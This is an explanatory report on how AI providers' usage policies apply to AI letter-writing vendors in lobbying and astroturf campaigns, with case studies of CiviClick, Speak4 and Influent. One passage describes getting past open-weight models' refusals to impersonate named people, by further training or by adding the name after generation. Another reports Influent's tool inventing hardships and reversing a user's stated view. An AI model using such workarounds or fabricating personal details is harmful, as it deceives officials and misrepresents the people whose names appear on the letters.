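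### Who counts as a user

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "users", the company's term for anyone who submits inputs to its products. They include individuals in its apps, businesses on its API, customers who reach Claude through cloud providers or authorised resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. The 2025 wording, which Rijo quotes for comparison, mentioned resellers and "passthrough access" but did not explicitly mention end users.

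In the landlords' campaign against the late-fee bill, the vendor is a user because its software sends the requests to Claude. A consultant who types the campaign's arguments into that software is an end user, and so is a supporter who fills in the form, even if she has never heard of Claude. The association has the strongest motive to hide its sponsorship, but it falls outside the definition of a user if it only pays the consultant and approves the plan, because it then submits nothing to Claude.

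Calling the supporter a user has little practical effect either, because Anthropic has no account of hers to suspend and she may never have seen its terms. The vendor, however, can lose access. It is also responsible for any comments its AI agent files by itself on an agency's website, because Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems.

Anthropic also requires customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft, and those customers' users, to comply with its usage policy. Cornelißen points out that the policy equally binds firms that reach Claude through Google Cloud or Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. Anthropic's older terms for Bedrock also required customers to follow Amazon's policies, which shows that a vendor can be bound by two companies' rules at once.

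On Google Cloud, the duties may be the same, but Anthropic can see less. A vendor working under Anthropic's March 2024 terms for the platform had to obey rules on hidden sponsors and false names. The terms stated that Anthropic had no access to customers' prompts or outputs (Anthropic, 2024), so it could not read the vendor's letters. It did receive usage data to monitor compliance.

Anthropic also made two changes to its enforcement section that matter to vendors. It used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, and it may now act if it suspects one. Rijo notes that the company also added warnings and limits on use to its possible responses, which had been throttling, suspension and termination. The lower threshold could be significant for an advocacy vendor because an outsider can seldom prove who paid for a letter. It also exposes an honest vendor to action based on a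 pattern of requests that only looks like astroturfing.

### The clauses that bear on a vendor

Anthropic's users may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence public opinion, officials or other decision-makers. This is Anthropic's most direct rule on astroturfed letters, and OpenAI has no equivalent. It covers letters about bills and regulations as well as elections.

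It is unclear what counts as concealment. In many ordinary campaign letters, the sender writes only "I urge you to vote no" and does not name the organisation that supplied the text. The omission is intentional if a client tells the vendor to keep its name out, but if the template simply has no line for a sponsor, the vendor can argue that nobody meant to conceal anything. Anthropic does not say whether the letter itself must name the sponsor, or whether a notice on the vendor's website or a public lobbying filing would be enough. Nor does it say how far back a vendor must trace the payments. If the landlords' association set up a group called Neighbours for Fair Housing and the letters named that group, this would look like misrepresentation by the association, but the vendor might believe the group was genuine.

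Anthropic forbids users from creating fake personas or organisations, or impersonating real ones, to mislead people about who is speaking or "how widely a view is held". Its examples are astroturfing and sockpuppets (accounts run under false identities). The section on disinformation has a similar ban but exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

This clause covers a vendor that signs a stranger's name or invents a constituent. It fits poorly with an astroturf campaign of willing supporters, because they are real and nobody is impersonating them. Against that kind of campaign, Anthropic would have to rely on the rule about sponsorship. The clause is harder to apply when the signatory is real but the model invents details about her life. If the letter has her describe two flats she lets to pay for her retirement, when she owns none, it arguably presents a fake persona under a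 real name. It is also false, which breaks another rule.

Anthropic prohibits users from hiding the common source of their content by spreading it through outlets or accounts that are only "ostensibly independent". Anthropic probably had fabricated news sites and social media accounts in mind, but the wording could also cover four thousand supporters' email accounts if a vendor varies the letters so that the staff who read them won't notice the campaign. Naming the organiser in each letter would be a good defence, because it would disclose the common source.

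In its policy's section on democratic processes, Anthropic forbids users to produce automated messages or calls "at scale" if they are meant for voters or officials and "conceal their artificial origin". The 2025 version had a similar rule. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not say how many messages or calls count as "at scale".

Anthropic's users may not "build, improve, maintain, or contribute to" tools designed to enable deceptive campaigns, including astroturfing and "scaled impersonation". Because the rule depends on what a tool is designed for, a letter-writing product does not become an astroturfing tool when one client lies about its identity. But a product that fills in names from a purchased voter list and sends the letters without asking anyone would be hard to explain as anything other than a tool for deception. A vendor that used Claude to write the code for such a product would break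 the rule, even if another company's model wrote every letter.

Anthropic also forbids users to market, sell or seek funding for any of these activities as a product or service, so it can act on a sales page or investor presentation before anyone has sent a letter. OpenAI's dispute with FiscalNote also began with publicity. Anthropic's present rules would allow the phrase "lobbying and advocacy industry" in such publicity, but not a promise to make one client look like a thousand unconnected citizens.

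### Does an approved letter conceal its artificial origin?

The main uncertainty is about the second test letter, which names the sponsor but does not disclose that software drafted it. Thousands of such letters may go to officials. Whether the vendor breaks the rule on automated messages depends on whether the letters are "automated" and whether they conceal an "artificial origin".

The vendor's best argument is that the letter originates with the supporter, who holds the opinion, saw the text and decided to send it. On this view, a message has an artificial origin when no person has adopted it as their own, as with a program that calls voters and pretends to be a volunteer. Other parts of the policy fit this reading. Anthropic requires disclosure of AI use from consumer-facing chatbots and in eleven "high-risk" areas such as medicine, credit and housing, but letters to officials are not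 among them. It has also dropped the rule in its 2023 and 2024 policies against presenting results as human-generated. The current policy bans convincing people that they are interacting with a human when they are not, and a legislator who replies to letter 2 will reach a human.

However, a single click may not always satisfy Anthropic's rule on bulk messages to officials. Anthropic wrote that rule in addition to its general rules against impersonation and hidden sponsors, and it would add little if a click were always enough. An official who receives four thousand differently worded letters will naturally assume that four thousand people each wrote their own. The software created that impression, and nothing in the letters corrects it. Anthropic forbids only "intentional" concealment of sponsorship, but its rule on automated messages has no such qualifier, so failing to correct the impression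 might be enough to violate the rule.

The vendor's reading is probably the better one if the supporter can read and change her letter before it goes, but it becomes less convincing the less she is involved. A supporter who ticks a box once to authorise letters on every future housing bill has not approved any particular letter, and the software determines when each is sent and what it says. A vendor that instructs the model to add spelling mistakes so that staff will think a person typed the letter is concealing its origin, however the rules are read. For election campaigns, OpenAI prohibits individualised messages even when a human reviews them. Anthropic has not said what difference human review makes here, so a cautious vendor might state in the letter that the supporter used an AI drafting tool.

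Another clause could apply even to the resident in letter 1. In its section on fraud, Anthropic tells users not to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", and she is submitting an AI-assisted letter to a senator. But the clause also deals with plagiarism, and the corresponding line in the two earliest versions referred to academic dishonesty. Anthropic is much more likely to have coursework and professional assignments in mind than letters from constituents.

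### The rules applied to the four letters

| Test letter | June 2024 policy | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A resident's own points, drafted with AI | A breach, read literally | Within the rules |
| 2. A vendor's varied letters, approved by click, sponsor named | A breach | Probably within the rules, if the approval is real |
| 3. The same letters, sponsor hidden | A breach | A breach of the rule on sponsorship |
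| 4. A letter in the name of someone who never agreed | A breach | A breach of the rules on impersonation |

Anthropic and OpenAI now differ mainly over letter 2, which OpenAI's ban on lobbying probably forbids. Anthropic's treatment is fairer to the tenants' union that names itself in every letter, but it is harder to apply because Anthropic must distinguish letter 2 from letter 3, and both may come from identical requests.

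### Other providers' rules

In 2024 and 2025 the other large providers mostly relied on general bans on deception and had no separate rule on lobbying. They revise these policies often, so a vendor choosing a model would need to check the current wording.

Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, barred impersonating a person without disclosure in order to deceive. It also barred misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, and claims that generated content was created solely by a human. Letter 4 would be impersonation under these rules. The other letters make no claim about who drafted them, so the rule on human authorship would probably not apply to them. Google could treat the hidden sponsor in letter 3 as a deceptive practice, but none of its rules mentioned sponsorship.

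Microsoft's 2024 code of conduct for customers using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud came closer to Anthropic's approach. It prohibited deceptive content about civic participation, fake accounts, automated inauthentic activity, and claiming to represent a person or organisation without explicit permission. The last of these describes letter 4 almost exactly.

In 2025, Amazon's much shorter responsible AI policy for its cloud customers barred intentional disinformation or deception and unauthorised impersonation, but it had no specific rules on lobbying or astroturfing. Most of the relevant restrictions on a vendor using Claude on Bedrock would therefore come from Anthropic's more detailed rules.

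xAI, which develops the Grok models, relied in early 2025 on broad instructions to obey the law, avoid harming people and not mislead them. An honest vendor would have had little to fear from such a policy, but it would also have found little guidance on how to disclose a sponsor.

### When the vendor runs the model itself

All these policies depend on the provider's control over access. A vendor can escape that control by downloading the published weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine how it responds, and running the model on its own machines. The developer then receives no requests, has no account to suspend and may not know that the vendor exists. The vendor gives up little by switching, because writing a persuasive page about late fees does not require the most capable model.

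The developer may still attach conditions to the licence. Meta's April 2025 licence terms for Llama 4 prohibited impersonating someone without consent, representing the output as human-generated and creating fake online engagement. A vendor that sent letters under strangers' names would break those terms and could lose its right to use the model. But Meta would have to find out about the letters, establish that Llama had produced them, and enforce the licence against a firm that already had a working copy of the model.

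Many other developers place fewer restrictions on users. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not restrict how people use the software, and several Chinese developers have released strong models under them. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025 and, in a short usage policy, asked users to comply with the law. A vendor barred from using OpenAI's API for lobbying could therefore download gpt-oss without accepting a ban on lobbying.

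Safety training may lead an open-weight model to refuse a request to impersonate a named person. A vendor can often remove such refusals by training the model further. More simply, it can ask the model for a letter from an unnamed worried landlord and add the person's name afterwards, which avoids the refusal.

The vendor still has to obey the law, and it may depend on other companies with their own rules, such as a cloud provider or an email delivery service. Anthropic's ban on building deceptive tools could also apply if the vendor's programmers use Claude, but Anthropic would have to recognise the product's purpose from the code.

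## CiviClick and the Southern California clean air vote

The 20,000 emails sent to a Southern California agency's board before its 2025 vote came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., vendor that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to the firm in February 2026, and its investigation is available from Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Three people told the agency they knew nothing about emails sent in their names. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent and says it did not use AI in this campaign.

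### The rules and the campaign against them

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in four counties around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which dealt with gas furnaces and water heaters. Both emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. SoCalGas, the region's gas utility, told the board in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) that under an early draft, residents would have to replace about 10 million units as the old ones wore out, and new buildings would need fully electric heating.

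The version that went to a vote was milder. According to Takemura's Canary Media article, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers were to raise electric heat pumps to 30 percent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, and to pay a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance they sold. Households could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district expected the rules to cut nitrogen oxides by 6 tons a day by 2060 and to save about 2,500 lives.

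Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to generate opposition. He and the firm's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the work in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections in August 2025. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters" quickly. Clevinger said CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its own database and generated more than 20,000 messages. Halfway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. Klink ordered a second round, which he said produced three times as many emails as the first.

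If Clevinger's total covers both rounds, they produced roughly 5,000 and 15,000 emails. Some people may have written in both, so there may have been well under 20,000 senders even if every email was genuine.

Klink also told the magazine that the rules covered heaters and air conditioners and would have forced new construction to go all-electric. The rules did not cover air conditioners, and the final version still allowed people to buy gas appliances. If CiviClick's outreach described the rules the same way, some willing supporters may have written to oppose a measure the board was not considering.

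### What the emails did to the vote

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 on 6 June 2025. Clevinger called this winning "by one vote", presumably because one switched vote would have produced a tie. Klink said CiviClick's work had made "the ultimate difference". Both men were advertising their services, but people inside the agency also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, since an agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments. The agency's spokeswoman could not say whether the emails had affected the vote.

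The board was also under other pressures, any of which could have changed one member's vote. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances and the strain on the power grid. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. In the weeks before the vote, the local US attorney, Bill Essayli, warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

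Even if every email was sincere, the total was a poor measure of public opinion. The 20,000 emails amount to about one for every 850 residents, and at least 95 percent of the people CiviClick approached evidently sent nothing. A board member who compared that total with the usual handful would have learned much more about the reach of Klink's campaign than about what the region wanted.

### Five replies from 172 people

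The volume of email made the agency's staff suspicious. Rainbow Yeung, a spokesperson, told Takemura that the agency's cybersecurity team had contacted 172 of the people named as senders and received five replies. Two of the five confirmed that they had sent letters, and three had no knowledge of them. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch from so few replies.

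In *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, writes that "a majority of respondents" had not submitted the comments in their names. This is accurate, but it omits that the majority was only three people out of five.

A Wilson interval is a standard way of estimating the range of proportions that a small random sample is compatible with. If p is the proportion observed, n the number of replies and z the value 1.96 that corresponds to 95 percent confidence, the limits are:

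(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 5, this gives (0.984 ± 0.576) / 1.768, or about 23 to 88 percent. For 20,000 emails, that is roughly 4,600 to 17,600 false attributions. The agency wrote to 172 people, enough for a useful estimate, but only five replied. If all 172 had replied and the same share had denied writing the emails, the interval would have been about 53 to 67 percent.

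Even the wide range assumes that the five people who replied were typical, and they may not have been. People whose names were used without their knowledge have more reason to reply than people who remember clicking a button, which would raise the share of denials. But an invented sender with a dead email address cannot reply, which would lower it. Without any assumption about the 167 people who did not reply, the check shows only that between 1.7 and 98.8 percent of those contacted would have denied writing.

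Some of the 172 names may have come from another firm's emails. Takemura describes them only as names on submitted comments. According to *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a searchable database built by groups that supported the rules, a Sacramento firm called Swing Strategies also submitted comments in bulk.

A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the list by phone, and all four said they had sent nothing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. Their complaints also deserve an answer, but they cannot be combined with the agency's five replies to estimate a rate, because the article does not report how he chose whom to call or how many people he tried. The database has a similar limitation because it invites residents to look themselves up and report a false comment, and people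 who did write will rarely use it to say so.

A denial does not always mean forgery. The person may have answered an advertisement about heating bills and clicked through two screens, then forgotten about it or not understood that an email would go to the air district. Someone else may have entered the person's name. These explanations affect who is at fault, but in each case the agency did not receive an opinion that the named person knowingly sent.

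### How CiviClick says its product works

CiviClick sells software and access to an audience. A client gives the software a default message or a document, and the firm's AI chooses a messaging strategy to suit the officials the campaign is aimed at. In CiviClick's *An AI-Powered Content Boom Is Coming to Advocacy*, Clevinger says a client can make the text more conservative or more progressive, more logical, happier or angrier. He says the software can also allow for regional dialect, such as the way someone from South Boston would speak, though a supporter from there presumably wouldn't need that help to write their own letter.

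How much supporters contribute to their letters varies. CiviClick told Fast Company that its platform asks people questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and tailors an email to the answers. CiviClick's *Winning at the Statehouse* recommends asking supporters how long they have worked in an industry and how many people they employ, and letting them edit a draft before it is sent. One heading reads "Authentic Messages Beat Astroturf Every Time". But in a guide for lobbyists, the firm also suggests using fields such as name, location and role to "assemble unique versions of the message", which it says makes offices less likely to filter the messages out. A letter made that way can differ from every other letter in the campaign even if the signatory contributed only her name, town and job.

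Clients can also control how fast emails arrive. In Campaigns & Elections' *Picking the Right Platform for Your Digital Advocacy Efforts*, a sponsored article, Clevinger calls this "email throttling" and says it can create a steady drumbeat of support. It could also make an organised campaign harder for an office to recognise, because a sudden burst of mail is one of the signs.

The audience comes from a database of activists tagged by the issues that interest them. Clevinger puts its size at several million people. On its website, CiviClick guarantees a client a set number of "conversions", meaning people who take the requested action, if it can first build an audience 40 to 50 times as large. In Southern California the audience was about 25 times the number of messages. That is a higher response rate than the guarantee assumes, but a prudent vendor would guarantee less than it expects to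 deliver, and some people may have written twice.

Klink said CiviClick had promised him specific results and reached its targets early in both rounds. A guarantee like this may tempt a vendor to accept doubtful names, because the vendor loses money or reputation if too few people respond. Nobody has produced evidence that CiviClick accepted any, but an agency that received a campaign with such a guarantee would still have good reason to ask how the vendor earned its fee.

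### CiviClick's denial and the evidence on consent

CiviClick did not answer the Los Angeles Times before the investigation appeared. It has since denied sending emails without people's consent or using AI to make up automated messages, according to QOSHE. Clevinger went further, telling the Times and Canary Media that the firm had not used its AI tools in this campaign at all. He confirmed that it offers clients AI to personalise messages. Product Hunt's *CiviClick AI*, a profile in the firm's name, mentions the air district in its title and says that campaign participants review policy information and enter their own contact details.

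Klink made a similar defence, telling the Times that the agency had failed to explain the cost of the rules and that CiviClick had made it easy for people to take their concerns directly to board members.

CiviClick may be able to prove its point about consent. In its guides, it advises clients to use clear opt-in language and to record where each supporter came from and when they signed up and last acted. If the firm kept such records in 2025, an investigator could match them to the 20,000 emails. Technical logs could also support CiviClick if they showed submissions from thousands of home connections across four counties, but thousands of submissions from a few machines would be very hard to explain. Neither the records nor the logs would prove that the right person had clicked in any particular case.

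The agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, called some oddities in the emails "disturbing". One email thanked him for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery, because a service that sends mail for its users may well send it all from one account. The thank-you note could be a targeting mistake, since CiviClick recommends thanking officials who already agree with a campaign. But it suggests that nobody read that email carefully before it went out. That fits badly with Clevinger's claim in the interview that the campaign engaged in "individual storytelling at a uniquely granular level".

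CiviClick delivered more than 20,000 opposition emails, and several people named as senders deny writing them. The wider allegation that the campaign used large numbers of identities without consent remains unproven.

### The evidence on AI

The Los Angeles Times reported that AI's role in the campaign was unclear, although the headline on the reprint calls the comments "AI-generated". Later accounts dropped the uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote of "at least 20,000 AI-generated public comments". The same description appears above CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a reprint of a Sierra Club press release. Planning Magazine reported in June 2026 that the agency had examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and did not conclude that AI had written them.

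The case that the campaign used AI rests mainly on CiviClick's own marketing. Wilkins found in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that the firm advertises an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines. Clevinger had also boasted that the campaign avoided standardised form letters and sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages". Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Canary Media he was highly sceptical of the denial.

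Clevinger could be telling the truth on both occasions, because personalised messages do not require a language model. Software has long been able to fill a supporter's town and occupation into a template and choose among several opening sentences. CiviClick also uses AI both to write and to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign, and his denial may not have covered both uses.

Because of this uncertainty, the Times has already had to correct Nichols's article, which first said that a group had used AI in a similar campaign in the Bay Area. The group had hired a vendor that advertises AI but said its campaign had not used any.

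### Who paid

Klink would not tell the Times who paid for the campaign or what it cost. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger said the messages were for "Matt and his client" and praised Klink for raising the money, so at least one other party was probably involved.

Suspicion has fallen on the gas industry. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. SoCalGas opposed the rules, and Takemura reports that the utility and its allies spread misleading information about them and encouraged mayors to speak against them. Sempra therefore had a motive and a connection to Klink, but this is not evidence of payment. California Strategies has more than 100 clients, including the California Apartment Association, and Klink also runs his own firm. Nichols writes that California Strategies ran the campaign, but the Times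 reported only that Klink did.

The funder may not have known that CiviClick was involved. In Campaigns & Elections' *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs*, Clevinger says that when CiviClick works through agencies, in many cases "the end client doesn't even know" about the firm, which removes its branding on request. If that happened here, the funder could truthfully say it had never heard of CiviClick, and supporters who filled in the form would not have seen the firm's branding.

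### Which of the test letters the campaign resembles

By CiviClick's account, willing supporters approved text that a vendor supplied, as in letters 2 and 3. The emails match letter 2 if they named a sponsor and letter 3 if they did not. Letter 3 is more likely, since Klink still declines to identify who paid. His taking credit for the campaign does not change this, because he did so in a trade magazine two months after the vote, too late to help the board.

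The advocates say at least some of the emails were like letter 4, sent in the names of people who never agreed. Both accounts could be true, because a campaign can recruit thousands of genuine supporters and also include names that somebody invented, mistyped or took from an old list. The board would have had the same difficulty either way, because all the emails reached it in the same form.

In all four test letters, software drafts the text. If Clevinger is right that software did not draft the campaign's emails, the campaign resembles the test letters only in how it handled consent and sponsorship, and a provider would have little basis for acting over these emails. The provider's rules could still apply to the rest of CiviClick's business.

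### A model without a name

The model CiviClick uses is not publicly known. Clevinger has described the technology as "a proprietary blend of different AI technology platforms", without saying whose. OneClickPolitics, a competitor, announced in *New Feature* that it had added ChatGPT to its platform, and suggested using it to create 10 to 15 versions of each campaign email. CiviClick's founders include former OneClickPolitics executives, but that doesn't show which model CiviClick uses.

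No provider has publicly said that it warned, restricted or suspended CiviClick. A provider may have acted privately, or investigated and found no breach. It may also not know that CiviClick uses its model, especially if the firm gets the model through a cloud company or runs an open-weight model itself.

Without the provider's name, it is impossible to tell which rules the firm has to follow. If one of its "platforms" is OpenAI's, its whole business of selling letters addressed to legislators probably breaks OpenAI's ban on lobbying, whether or not supporters consent. If it relies on Anthropic's models, honest campaigns are probably acceptable, and the question is whether the hidden sponsor and the disputed names break Anthropic's rules. If CiviClick uses models from several providers, it could be subject to several policies at once, and it would be able to move work to another provider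 if one cut it off.

It also means that residents and journalists cannot report the misuse to the right provider. A resident who finds her name on a false comment can still complain to the air district or to CiviClick. OpenAI acted against FiscalNote and Delphi after each had openly used its models, but no provider has been publicly identified in this case.

### The requests to prosecutors

A prosecutor could demand the contract, payment records and records of who clicked, which CiviClick and Klink have not volunteered. In February 2026, environmental and public health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate. The groups wanted both offices to consider consumer protection, identity fraud and public participation laws, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District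 Attorney to Investigate AI*. In March, 22 state and local elected officials made a similar request to Bonta and four district attorneys, and asked them to examine the Bay Area campaign too. Nichols conceded that existing law might not be clear enough to support prosecutions, and pointed to a pending state bill, SB 1159, as a possible remedy.

No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case in March. It is unclear whether a prosecutor has opened one since, because prosecutors often do not announce an investigation until they bring charges or close it. The air district also made its own inquiries. Nastri told the board in March that staff were considering a more "aggressive" way to check the comments. By June, the agency was considering a system that would require human verification for every submission.

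After the vote, the board sent the rules back to a committee, and as of March 2026 it had set no date for taking them up again.

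## Other AI letter and text campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Within about a month of the Southern California vote, CiviClick was delivering emails supporting a gas pipeline to a public board in North Carolina. Disputes over such campaigns have since become common. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that energy projects and green regulations were drawing high volumes of comments, often produced with automation and AI (quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process*, 2026).

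As with CiviClick, nobody has publicly identified the models behind its competitor Speak4, the letter-writing platform Influent or the main text-bot services, and no provider is known to have acted against any of them. These vendors are subject to OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules only if they use that company's models.

### The North Carolina pipeline

Williams, an Oklahoma energy company, wants to lay 24 miles of new pipe beside its existing Transco line near Winston-Salem. A federal commission decides on the permit, but companies and their opponents both seek resolutions from local boards and present them as the voters' view. In *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, Soraghan (2025) reports that emails supporting the project began reaching Forsyth County's seven commissioners in early July 2025. One commissioner, Dan Besse, counted between 1,000 and 1,500, and already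 knew something odd was going on before he opened one from an address that began with "sexdemon".

Besse and the board's chair, Don Martin, wrote back to some of the senders. Martin later told a Williams employee that these constituents "didn't know who Transco was" and wanted to know why he was emailing them. The commissioners contacted too few people to estimate how many of the emails were false.

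Williams gave two accounts of how people had agreed to take part. A corporate representative said residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page, after a chance to check the draft, and that someone might have forgotten sending one. But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for the company, told the board that Williams had asked unnamed "groups" to contact officials. When Besse asked whether the senders had opted to send this particular message, Atchie replied that they opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure, meeting reliable energy needs".

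If Atchie was right, supporters had given general permission earlier, and somebody else decided when to use it and for which project. That would explain why people did not recognise the name Transco. It might also explain why emails arrived at 3 a.m., although software can delay sending an email that a person approved during the day. Atchie's account and the corporate representative's can't both be true of the same email.

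Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said that a third company, which he could not name, had used the platform on Williams's behalf. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone," he told Soraghan. "We're a conduit." Yet in an interview published weeks earlier, he had described how CiviClick approached half a million people from its own database for the campaign in Southern California. The firm may well sell both the use of its platform and its own outreach. Williams suggested that CiviClick could provide contact details for the sender of each message. Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked about that.

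There is little evidence that AI wrote these emails. Carolina Political Review (2025) points to the AI message generator that CiviClick advertises, but the commissioners received hundreds of near-identical messages, which is what an ordinary form letter produces.

In July 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic still banned developers from using their models for lobbying. If CiviClick had used either company's model to write the emails, it would probably have broken the rules even if every sender had agreed. Saying that it only passed on the senders' views would not have been much of a defence, since CiviClick would have been the provider's customer. Under Anthropic's current policy, whether the emails were allowed would depend on consent, and a general opt-in to "energy infrastructure" is hardly consent to a letter about a named pipeline. The emails mentioned Williams as the project's owner, but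 a commissioner could not tell from that mention that the company was also behind the campaign.

The campaign did not help Williams. Atchie apologised and said the company had asked the groups to stop. In late August the board of four Republicans and three Democrats voted unanimously to ask federal officials to deny the permit unless Williams resolved the board's safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the sloppy emails had not caused that result but had made him wonder how carefully the company maintained its pipes.

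### Speak4 and the Bay Area Air District

A much smaller campaign targeted the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution in nine counties around San Francisco. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog that follows utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 emails to the district's board members through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* reported that residents denied sending them. The newspaper confirmed that at least 10 were sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of those people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said he felt as if "someone is cyberhacking me".

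Ten of 85 is about 12 percent. If none of the ten had forgotten, this is a minimum for the set, since some of the other 75 emails may not be genuine either. The Southern California agency had only three denials, out of more than 20,000 emails. The Bay Area figure is therefore better evidence of a serious problem with consent, although it doesn't cover any emails the institute did not obtain.

The vendor was Speak4, and the client was the Common Sense Coalition, a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group. The council's members include Chevron, Phillips 66 and the Western States Petroleum Association. Their membership connects them to the campaign but doesn't show that they paid for it, and the Sierra Club itself lists the funder as unknown. The Sierra Club calls this an AI campaign, but the coalition has said that it used no AI. Takemura wrote only that such comments "may or may not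 have been AI-generated".

The emails called for studies of the economic and social effects of the district's rules. The Sierra Club says the district already carries out such studies because the law requires them, so supporters who signed willingly may have asked for something that already existed. The emails went privately to board members, so opponents of the campaign could not respond to the argument until the institute obtained copies.

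Eighty-five letters might not count as "scaled" use under either provider's policy, but the rules on impersonation have no such threshold. If Speak4 used an OpenAI or Anthropic model to produce the letter that carried Clewis's name, and he never agreed to it, that one letter would breach them. Whether Speak4 was at fault would still depend on where his name came from, because a client can upload a bad list and a recruiter paid by the signature can invent entries.

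In March 2026 advocates asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and three district attorneys to investigate. Five months later an AI letter campaign targeted Bonta.

### Letters to the attorney general on the Paramount merger

California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 11 other state attorneys general had sued to block Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, a deal his office valued at $110 billion in *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger*. In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians asking them to tell Bonta that his opposition could eliminate thousands of jobs in the state. Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, had reportedly threatened to move the studio out of California. The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026)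 reported that the group had existed only since June and that several of its directors had worked as political consultants.

The group sent its letters through Influent, an AI vendor founded by Tanner Kelly, who also co-founded the group and acts as its spokesman. Clevinger could say he was an outsider to the pipeline campaign, but Kelly has a role in both vendor and client, so Influent can hardly claim not to know what the group was doing.

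Rachel Antell, an archival producer who opposes the merger, tried the tool on 20 August and described the result in The Contrarian. The website suggested that she describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. She instead typed a 14-word message thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. A draft soon appeared in her email account with her name, email address and ZIP code at the bottom. The draft described a time "when finding consistent work felt impossible" and urged Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the merger, though she had written neither. The software left her to review the draft and press Send.

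This single test by an opponent doesn't show how often the tool invented things. Kelly replied that Antell had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and given it a contrary answer to see what would happen. That is a reasonable response to the complaint about the reversed opinion, since few opponents of the merger would send such a letter by accident, but it doesn't adequately address the invented memory. A supporter of the merger is more likely than Antell to send the letter after a quick glance, and Bonta's staff would then read about a hardship that never happened.

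Kelly conceded this much in an email to Antell, saying she had found something that "should not have happened" and that the group had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system inventing personal details. By the time *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) published his reply on 10 September, the website said the survey had closed. Antell found no notice there advising earlier participants to check what the tool had written for them.

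The group had used a stricter filter in Tennessee, where in July it texted Knox County residents in support of Flock, a company that makes licence-plate cameras for the police. Sledge (2026) reported in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that Ashley Smith, a mother of four, noticed the website would give her text only if she said she supported the cameras. Cleveland residents received similar texts about licence-plate readers from somebody called "Sam", with a link to an online poll. According to Signal Cleveland, people who clicked "support" and answered another question got a tailored email to send, and each council member received about 20 emails.

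Although an advocacy group has no duty to write letters for its opponents, a person who answers what looks like a poll may expect her answer to count whichever side she takes. In these campaigns, officials heard from only one side.

Kelly denies that the Paramount campaign was astroturfing and points to the "hundreds of real people" who took part, a figure he later raised to thousands. He told The Intercept that the group does not disclose its funders but operates "independently of Paramount". Neither real participants nor operational independence rules out a hidden sponsor. Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the texts, and Paramount did not respond.

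In Tennessee, the group did name a corporate partner. It said on its website that Flock had contributed its experience with public safety technology, but that the group had "independently designed and managed" the campaign. The text message Smith received revealed little of this. Anthropic's rule on concealed sponsorship leaves unclear whether a notice on a website is enough.

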